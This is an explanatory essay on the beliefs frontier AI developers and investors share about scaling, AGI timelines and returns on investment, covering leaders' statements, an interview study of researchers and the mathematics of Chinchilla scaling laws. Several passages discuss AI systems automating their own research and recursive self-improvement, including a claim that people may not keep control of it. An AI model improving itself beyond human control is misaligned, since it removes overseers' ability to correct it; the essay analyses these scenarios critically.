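# What frontier AI developers and their investors assume about scaling, and how critics contest it

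## What the shared premises are

The San Francisco Consensus is a set of beliefs about artificial intelligence that, according to Eric Schmidt, most of the people leading its development share. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and now runs the rocket company Relativity Space. He used the phrase in talks during 2025, at first as a kind of inside joke, and then wrote an essay about it for the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford series. The volume covers the economics of advanced AI and is dated 11 December 2025 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, 2025).

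In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt writes that AI experts disagree about extinction, regulation and whether to publish their models, but share "at least three central premises" (quoted in the original English by Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They expect ever-larger models to keep driving rapid progress, as the so-called scaling laws suggest. They also expect superintelligence to emerge within two to five years, and the resulting technology to bring "unprecedented benefits to humanity". The economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report a similar convergence in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. They write that leading laboratories and researchers increasingly expect AI to match people in virtually all cognitive domains within a decade, and that company leaders speak of it happening within years.

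Schmidt uses the word "consensus" to draw a comparison with the Keynesian consensus after the Second World War, when governments took on the job of steadying demand, and the Washington consensus of the 1980s and 1990s, which favoured open trade, privatisation and fiscal discipline. He writes that each mixed observable truth with ideological commitment, and that popularity did not make either one true. He applies the warning to his own circle, which in the 2000s was far too optimistic about the internet's effects on society. He adds that some leading thinkers doubt that language models can lead to human-level AI at all, that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace and the social effects, and that China has focused less on human-level AI than on putting AI to practical use.

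Schmidt's talks give other timetables, for different events. In Washington in April 2025, he described the consensus as human-level AI within three to five years, with human extinction among the risks, according to RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026). In Paris that July, he said the consensus was that "the entire world will change" in two to six years, according to Sadki's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (2025). By March 2026, it was superintelligence within two to three years, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). Schmidt's own dates are later, so he is better read as a well-placed reporter of the consensus than as someone who shares its timetable. At Davos in January 2026, Delo's *Nekdanji šef Googla* reports, he said that human-level AI would take somewhat longer than the two or three years San Francisco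 expects, and that superintelligence was 10 to 20 years away. In Paris he had said it would arrive within a decade.

He has also qualified the part about benefits. In July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists, researchers and technology leaders in a statement warning of "large-scale job displacement". Santa Barbara Independent's *Eric Schmidt, Santa Barbara Resident and Former Google CEO* (2026) notes that days earlier he had warned in the New York Times of social tension if the gains stay with a small group of companies. The total benefit could be very large even if most people see little of it.

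### Models, training and inference

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, often hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random parameter values, compares the model's output with real text, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

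Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.92. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.8 cuts the error to 0.22. Pretraining, the first stage, repeats this process over enormous quantities of text, code and other data. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how the average error falls as the model, the data and the amount of computation grow. They don't predict what a model with a given error can do in an office or a laboratory. Schmidt's version, in which bigger models drive "rapid progress", therefore goes beyond the formulas.

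Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored better. The method works best where results can be checked easily and reliably, as when a program is run against tests or a proof is verified. Schmidt calls mathematics and programming "scale-free" because this checking lets a system generate its own practice material without waiting for people to supply it.

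Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed. Developers call the calculation done in training and inference "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Inference takes roughly two per parameter per token. One short answer needs little compute, but recent "reasoning" models write long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, and an agent (a model set up to take an action, read the result and choose the next action) may run for hours. Developers can therefore use more compute to train a model or to run it, and the claim that scaling works now covers both.

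### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but developers define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, avoids the term and instead describes "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, has the same computer access as a remote employee, can work alone on tasks of days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes, requires a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have".

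The charter sets an economic test, so a system could meet it while lacking some human ability that few employers pay for. Hassabis's definition excludes such a system. Amodei's requires more ability than almost any living person has, but does not require a body. In 2025 Amodei predicted that his version would arrive in two to three years, and Hassabis predicted three to five years for his. They may disagree about AI or only about definitions.

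Whether Claude, the Anthropic model that many companies use to run agents, counts as AGI depends on the definition. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale whose lowest general level, "emerging AGI", requires a system to equal or slightly beat an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at that level, and Claude in 2026 easily meets that standard. Claude does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, partly because a great deal of valuable work is manual. Schmidt said in March 2026 that current robots could not assemble a rocket. Claude also falls short on autonomy, even in programming, where these systems are strongest. Schmidt described a start-up programmer who writes a specification and a test, leaves the system running from seven in the evening until about four in the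 morning, and looks at the result after breakfast. The programmer still chooses the goal and defines success. Amodei's definition does not require physical ability, so under it the dispute would be over how Claude compares with Nobel laureates.

Superintelligence is the higher bar. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularised the term, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Schmidt sets the bar higher still, at "intelligence beyond the sum of all humans", in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). The test he proposed in Paris is whether a system can prove something we know to be true with a proof no human can understand. As stated, the test is too easy, because mathematicians have had computer-assisted proofs with casework too long to check by hand since the four-colour theorem in 1976, and nobody considers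 those programs superintelligent. He presumably means that the ideas in the proof would be beyond us, which is much harder to verify.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The Digitalist Papers editors mean AI that brings an economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, only faster. They also require systems that surpass the most capable people in several fields, while in Schmidt's essay the systems need only outperform people at many tasks. Under a purely economic definition, which Wladawsky-Berger finds increasingly common in policy circles, AI could transform the economy without reaching human-level cognition.

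### The nine premises

Schmidt's three premises compress several claims that can come apart. Separated out, and with the strategic beliefs that usually accompany them, they make nine:

1. **Returns to compute continue.** Each further multiplication of compute keeps buying a worthwhile gain in ability.
2. **The inputs can keep growing.** Chips, electricity, data and money will not run short before the gains arrive.
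3. **Present methods nearly suffice.** Large neural networks with pretraining and reinforcement learning need at most modest additions to reach AGI.
4. **AGI is near.** It is a few years away, not decades.
5. **AI speeds up AI research.** Systems take over the work of building their successors, and progress accelerates.
6. **The economy is transformed.** Growth, science and work change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.
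7. **Revenue repays the investment.** Customers will pay enough, soon enough, to cover what developers and their backers spend.
8. **The leading country gains a lasting advantage.** A lead at the decisive moment turns into durable economic and military power.
9. **Somebody will build it anyway, so careful developers should lead.** Abstaining would only hand the frontier to less careful people.

Schmidt asserts that scaling will continue to bring returns, and he implicitly assumes the premises about inputs and methods. His two-to-five-year forecast is for superintelligence, which requires AGI first and, in most versions, AI that improves itself. His three premises don't include the last two items, but he has said things close to both. In Paris he warned that a country which falls behind may conclude it will "never catch up", and in March 2026 he called AI progress "not stoppable or controllable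 by any government".

### How they chain together

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined nearly all of these claims into one argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the fullest early statement of the outlook. He compares GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student. He attributes the gain to two trends, each worth about half an order of magnitude a year: more physical compute, and algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Together they multiply "effective compute" about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. To this he adds "unhobbling", his word for changes such as tools and longer reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. If the trends hold, he argues, another jump of the same size should produce models that can do the job of an AI researcher by about 2027.

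From there the argument feeds on itself. Hundreds of millions of copies could do AI research, and he thinks they might squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. That takes AI from human level to far beyond it. The build-up needs vast sums, with single computing clusters costing a trillion dollars or more by the end of the decade, and he expects growing AI revenue to draw the money in. Superintelligence then gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage. So the United States and its allies must get there before China, guard the laboratories' secrets, and in the end bring the work under government control. (This is a more national version of the claim that careful developers should lead; his careful party is a state.)

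One objection is that even someone who finds every link in a chain this long plausible should expect the chain as a whole to fail. If a reader gives each link a probability of 80% and treats the links as independent, the chance that five of them all hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For all nine it is about 13%.

It is right to multiply the probabilities, but not as if the links were independent. Each factor should be the probability of a link *given that the earlier ones hold*. If the first link has an 80% chance and each of the other four rises to 95% once its predecessors are in place, their joint probability is about 65%. Five claims at 80% each can have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the claims are related. Any scenario will look unlikely if it is split into enough steps and the reader forgets to raise the later probabilities.

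Most of these premises reinforce one another. If extra compute keeps producing better models, customers pay more, investors supply more capital, and the capital buys more compute. Schmidt estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion, so a hundred gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, and few would invest that much in models that had stopped improving. Self-improving AI would also connect the later premises. Schmidt gives the example of a company with a thousand good researchers that switches on software able to do their work, and can then run perhaps a million copies, as many as its electricity allows. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that a system able to develop its own successor would "utterly transform the economy". In March 2026, Schmidt said such self-improvement was "not happening yet".

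Some of these premises are in tension, though enthusiasts mention this less. If present methods nearly suffice, rivals can copy them, which makes a lead harder to keep. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports Schmidt saying in October 2026 that China's lag had shrunk to about six months, from one or two years not long before. The belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway assumes that competitors are close behind, but a lasting advantage requires that they never catch up. Both can be true only if the race stays close up to some threshold, usually taken to be rapid self-improvement, after which the leader pulls away.

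Several of the nine premises could be false while the others hold. If the leader's advantage proves temporary, models would still improve and economies might still change, but the case for racing would be weaker. If developers could agree to hold back, the technical forecasts would stay the same, but the companies would lose their main justification for building what they call dangerous. Even if AI research doesn't accelerate, perhaps because a million AI agents can't get enough chips for their experiments, AGI could still arrive at the ordinary pace of research. And even if AGI is decades away, less capable systems could transform whole industries before then.

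The revenue premise is harder to isolate. Schmidt said in Paris that most executives expect overcapacity within two or three years, each confident that "the other guys are going to lose all their money". He was firmer in an October 2026 interview, reported in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), where he denied there is a financial bubble and pointed to Anthropic's sales growth. If only a few firms lost money, the technology would remain and the data centres would change owners. Losses across the industry would cut off capital and, as a result, the growth in compute that Aschenbrenner's dates depend on. A failure of returns to compute would do the most damage, because it would weaken the reason to invest, the case for present methods and the short timetable. A new method could still lead to AGI, but nobody could predict the date by extrapolating a trend.

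## Who holds the premises, and how firmly

### What researchers say anonymously

Chief executives state these beliefs to audiences that include investors and regulators, so they have more reason to tailor what they say than researchers who speak anonymously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere. The interviews were about the fifth premise, that AI will speed up AI research, so they bear only indirectly on the other eight.

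The interviewers spoke to 25 of the 182 people they invited. They found seven through a literature search for terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. They had asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier developer and four had left one. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students, so the paper's phrase "leading researchers" overstates the standing of some of the group. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

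Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify every other risk. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which tools first speed up programming, then systems handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally systems run whole research cycles alone. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself.

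That shows less agreement than it seems to, because people can call a risk urgent without expecting it to happen. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Since there were 25 people in total, at least 11 must have both ranked the risk near the top and doubted that growth would be explosive.

The participants disagreed about how hard it would be to automate research. One professor described research as an enormous search over design choices, which enough compute could automate, and saw no obstacle to replacing the work of a PhD student. A PhD student thought current language models could not produce ideas that change a field's direction, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.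 Eleven named compute as a possible limit, and five named data.

They also disagreed about whether companies would release such systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. (The abstract's figure of 17 of 25 expecting internal use doesn't match that breakdown.) They were divided on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured more transparency.

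Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. One lab researcher attributed the labs' view to first-hand experience, saying that people inside had watched progress disprove the objections of two years earlier. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raises such scenarios risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

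The 80% describes the 25 people interviewed and is not a reliable estimate for all AI researchers. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91%, and this sample was far from random. The search terms and workshops favoured people who already thought about self-improvement. MATS, an AI safety training programme, funded the study and supplied some of the contacts. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The comparison between seven lab employees and nine academics rests on even less data. The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view, and they predate all of the company leaders' 2026 statements.

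### What the leaders have said

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. The term usually means the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow or control. A year earlier, Altman had written that "the takeoff has started". Demis Hassabis was more careful in May 2026, when he placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was less careful when he posted on 22 November 2026 that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

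Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the field's most persistent critics, responded to the summer's claims by saying that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He has a point, since most of the claims are too vague for anyone to check.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more specific in 2026, putting progress toward AGI at "70 to 80%", according to R&D World. He expected AGI within a couple of years, in a "jagged" form that handles almost any intellectual task on a computer but still fails at some easy ones. He is betting on one model architecture for speech, images and text. He also said that OpenAI lacked the compute to sustain separate lines of development, which slightly qualifies the premise that the inputs can keep growing.

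At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg told staff in a June 2025 memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight" (quoted in Quartz, *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*). A month later he claimed to have seen "glimpses" of systems improving themselves and compared the coming change to the agricultural revolution (Jackson, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*).

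Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, made the fullest recent case that "superintelligence is arriving" in a post on X on 22 November 2026, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, worked out with Claude. Wang treated the claim as a turning point and compared it with December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began solving the hardest problems in a high-school mathematics competition. Raj (2026) sets out Wang's reasoning in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Wang argued that after o3, models had enough raw intelligence for most jobs but lacked practical skills, and that two years of work on those gaps produced today's programming, hacking and agent abilities. He said the remaining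 gaps in *every* field are now know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation". He added that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI can soon automate that too.

Wang's argument relies on a proof that mathematicians were still checking when he posted. Even if the proof is correct, it comes from mathematics, where a system can practise against reliable checks. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, deny that people and machines climb a "single ladder". Wang's step from the hardest mathematics to everything else depends on such a ladder. The word "experimentation" also includes slow work. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that confirming a new drug takes months or years in the laboratory, however good the idea.

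Unusually for someone in his job, Wang called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely, and he doubted that people could keep control of unconstrained self-improvement. Common Dreams reports that the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian broadly agreed but pointed out that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. In a post the next day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang pointed to Meta's delayed launch of its Muse model and to Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to direct most of their compute to customers "rather than towards recursive self-improvement".

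Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of these firms their chips, accepts the investment case but rejects much of the rest. In February 2026 he claimed that AI companies with twice the compute would have four times the revenue, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*. He has called talk of a singularity "made up", and in January he said that no researcher had "any reasonable ability to create god AI", a single system with a full grasp of language, molecules and physics (TechRadar, *'Don't be a doomer'*).

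Huang says that AGI is here, but he sets a lower standard for it. Earlier in 2026 his example of AGI was an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars; he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn reports that at a technology summit in September he called self-driving cars superintelligent within their narrow domain and described self-improvement as a set of ordinary engineering techniques whose name some people had turned into a scare word. Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* reports his argument at the same summit that the contest with China depends on getting AI into businesses, schools and factories as well as on building the strongest model first.

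Investors' beliefs are harder to infer, because a person can invest in a company without sharing its beliefs. A fund that sees a 10% chance of a twentyfold return and a 90% chance of losing everything still expects, on average, to double its money. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026 as delighted that the White House did not want to regulate AI, but their reaction is little evidence of when they expect AGI.

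Prices may be more revealing. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that if explosive growth were coming, it should show up in real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. According to her headline, the market does not care. In July, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% chance of announcing AGI by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*.

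Two investors have stated their positions on the premises in writing. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* and then founded a hedge fund named after it, and Eric Schmidt co-founded the venture firm Innovation Endeavors. The table compares their positions with those of the company leaders. Each verdict is dated by the statement it is based on, and a dash means that the speaker's statements do not show whether they accept the premise.

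| | Returns to compute | Inputs can grow | Present methods | AGI is near | AI speeds up research | Economy transformed | Revenue repays | Lasting lead | Built anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | – | – | – | Holds, Jun 2025 | Holds, Jul 2026 | Holds, Jun 2025 | – | – | Qualifies, Sep 2026 |
| Brockman | – | Qualifies, 2026 | Holds, 2026 | Holds, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
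| Amodei | – | – | – | Holds, 2025 | – | Holds, 2024 | – | – | Qualifies, Sep 2026 |
| Hassabis | – | – | – | Holds, 2025 | Holds, May 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Musk | – | – | – | Holds, Nov 2026 | Holds, Nov 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Zuckerberg | – | – | – | Holds, Jun 2025 | Holds, Jul 2025 | Holds, Jul 2025 | – | – | – |
| Wang | – | – | Holds, Nov 2026 | Holds, Nov 2026 | Holds, Nov 2026 | Holds, Nov 2026 | – | – | Qualifies, Nov 2026 |
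| Huang | – | – | Rejects, Jan 2026 | Qualifies, Sep 2026 | Qualifies, Sep 2026 | Qualifies, Sep 2026 | Holds, Feb 2026 | Qualifies, Sep 2026 | – |
| Aschenbrenner | Holds, Jun 2024 | Holds, Jun 2024 | Holds, Jun 2024 | Holds, Jun 2024 | Holds, Jun 2024 | Holds, Jun 2024 | Holds, Jun 2024 | Holds, Jun 2024 | Holds, Jun 2024 |
| Schmidt | Holds, Dec 2025 | – | – | Qualifies, Jan 2026 | Qualifies, Mar 2026 | Qualifies, Jul 2026 | Holds, Oct 2026 | Qualifies, Oct 2026 | Holds, Mar 2026 |

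In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both called for developers to pace themselves. That makes sense only if rivals might hold back too, so both men count as qualifying the last premise.

### Do they believe it because it pays?

Frontier developers spend enormous sums before the revenue arrives, so they depend on investors who will pay for a future product, and who will pay more the bigger they expect it to be. Marcus describes the result as "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, and he has compared Altman's escalating promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, the convicted founder of Theranos. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that they do it by growing revenue and managing expectations. If investors back whichever founders expect the most, the best-funded founders will be the most optimistic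 ones even if nobody lies, and some of them will be sincere.

Huang uses the same argument against people who warn of catastrophe. He told CBS in September 2026 that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", adding that he did not know what their motives were (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He suspected that companies asking for new AI rules wanted relief from existing law. His critics question his motives too. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, ties his optimism about AGI to chip sales. Exame's *CEO da empresa mais valiosa do mundo vê 'zero chance'* (2026) partly attributes his scepticism about doom to Nvidia's interests, since a slowdown would hurt the company. Both may be right, but a motive that could explain anything he says about AI doesn't help much in working out which of his claims are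 true.

The best evidence of sincerity comes from people who made sacrifices for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. Kevin Roose reported this in the New York Times in June 2024, and OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares. Also that June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed human extinction among the risks. Six of them withheld their names. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all of us" by the end of the decade, and staff at other companies made similar statements.

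Statements from people who stay at AI companies are weaker evidence of sincere belief than resignations, but they also suggest it. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. That would be an odd claim to make as marketing. Still, the people who resign are mostly researchers worried about safety, and their sincerity is little evidence that a finance chief believes revenue will cover the cost of a data centre.

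Selection can produce the same pattern without greed or deceit. Suppose one AI researcher in five thinks AGI is near, and believers are ten times as likely as sceptics to join a frontier developer. Then about 71% of the developer's researchers will be believers when they arrive, before they have seen any evidence from inside. These numbers are invented, but participants at the laboratories told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to move there from universities. The share of believers inside a laboratory is therefore weak evidence about whether its premises are true.

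Colleagues also influence people's views after they join a lab. Lab researchers in the study said that their leaders encourage talk of self-improving AI. In universities, the pressure favours scepticism. One participant said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, and a professor said that anyone who isn't criticising seems not to know enough. A reader who discounts the labs' views as groupthink has to discount some academic scepticism for the same reason. Part of the difference in views may also come from information, since lab staff see models and results months before outsiders do. The interviews can't separate these causes, because the same lab staff were selected, surrounded by believers and shown the evidence.

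A motive to make a forecast can weaken it as evidence. Suppose an investor gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and a chief executive would forecast it with 90% probability if it were coming and 60% if it weren't. Hearing the forecast should raise the investor's estimate to about 39%. If the executive would make the same forecast either way, the estimate should stay at 30%. An investor who discovers such a motive after hearing the forecast therefore has good reason to undo the increase, but not to go below 30%, because a sales pitch can be true. By the same logic, a call to slow down deserves more weight than a promise of abundance when it comes from someone who would lose sales by it, unless that person expects to gain in some other way.

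Huang's criticism is stronger when he doesn't question motives. He said that a 10% chance of AI causing societal collapse was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose estimate Huang was attacking, had already called such figures a "wild guess". But days earlier Huang had told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was 0%, an estimate for which he has no better scientific basis.

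## Does more computing power keep producing better models?

The first premise is that each multiplication of compute lowers a model's prediction error by an amount developers can estimate in advance, and that the lower error keeps turning into useful ability. Experiments support the first claim well over the range developers have tried. The second has held so far, but nobody has a general formula for predicting how much ability a given drop in error will produce. Since 2024, much of the gain has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which follow different scaling curves.

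### From a hunch to a formula

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the idea its best-known statement in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* summarizes the essay as saying that general methods using brute computation usually work better than attempts to rebuild human thinking from scratch. Dario Amodei had made a similar argument in a 2017 internal note at OpenAI on what he called the "big blob of compute". He argued that clever techniques matter less than the amount of compute, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at scale.

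Both men were generalising from experience. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, supplied measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, meaning that each doubling of one of these cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Changing a network's depth or width had little effect within a wide range.

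Kaplan's paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's use of much smaller models and partly to his use of the same training schedule length for every model, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

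The researchers then tested their advice against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, over four times as much text as Gopher was trained on. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and was cheaper to run.

The formula they fitted to their results is

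L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. A and B set the size of those penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which more compute can remove.

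In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original formula fitted those points badly. Its confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed that its fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best answer. Rounding in the published exponents made the fit worse.

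| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Reducible loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss at ten times each | 0.124 | 0.069 |

The correction helped the theory. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the corrected fit implies about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two estimation methods and the ratio it used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the practical guidance robust. Developers often deliberately ignore that guidance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-token rule minimises loss for a fixed *training* budget, so a company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model on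 far more text to save money each time the model runs.

The exact numbers in scaling laws are less trustworthy than the general shape of the curves. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers don't report those choices. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that extrapolates better in most of its tests. On one large collection of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. But the two formulas did about equally badly in the furthest extrapolation from that full collection. This is a problem for investors, who are relying on predictions about models far larger than any used to fit the formulas.

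### What a hundredfold increase buys

Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. Multiplying both its parameters and its training tokens by ten would take a hundred times as much compute. With Hoffmann's published values, this would reduce the penalty for limited size from 0.083 to 0.038 and the penalty for limited data from 0.163 to 0.086, halving the reducible loss from about 0.25 to about 0.12. With the corrected values, halving it would take only about fifty times the compute.

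The total loss falls much less, from 1.94 to 1.81, or about 6%. The probability the model typically gives to the token that actually comes next rises from about 14% to about 16%. These small gains compound over a passage, so across 100 tokens the larger model gives the real text a probability roughly 200,000 times higher. A second hundredfold increase in computing power would halve the reducible loss again, but the total would fall by only 0.06.

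Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, finds the returns to added compute shockingly poor. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the exponent for compute in Kaplan's paper is only about 0.05, so halving the loss requires 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. This is hard to see in the famous scaling charts because both axes are logarithmic, which makes the curves look like straight lines.

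Ord's million and the hundred in the worked example measure different things, because Ord halves the whole loss and uses a formula with no floor. In the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve the loss of 1.94, because loss cannot fall below 1.69. Percentage changes in loss are also a misleading guide to quality. Halving the loss from 6 to 3, as in Ord's example, raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

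The basic complaint still holds when the units change. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He cites estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every step, but the next step still takes many times more than the last.

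Ord doesn't conclude that the developers were foolish. When they found the scaling laws, the largest training runs were tiny compared with what a large company could afford, so they had room to increase compute by a factor of thousands. A system that could do half the world's work would also be worth an enormous sum. Whether a small reduction in loss is worth the money depends on what the model can do as a result.

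### From lower loss to useful ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with what a customer wants. Loss can fall because a model has learned how recipes usually begin or because it has learned to find an error in a proof, and the average doesn't show which. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that the industry has used "scaling" to mean first larger models, then more and better data, then reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It argues that the clear relationship is between the number of parameters, the amount of data of a fixed kind, and the loss on more data of that kind.

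Developers can sometimes predict ability too. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. It also said some abilities remained hard to predict.

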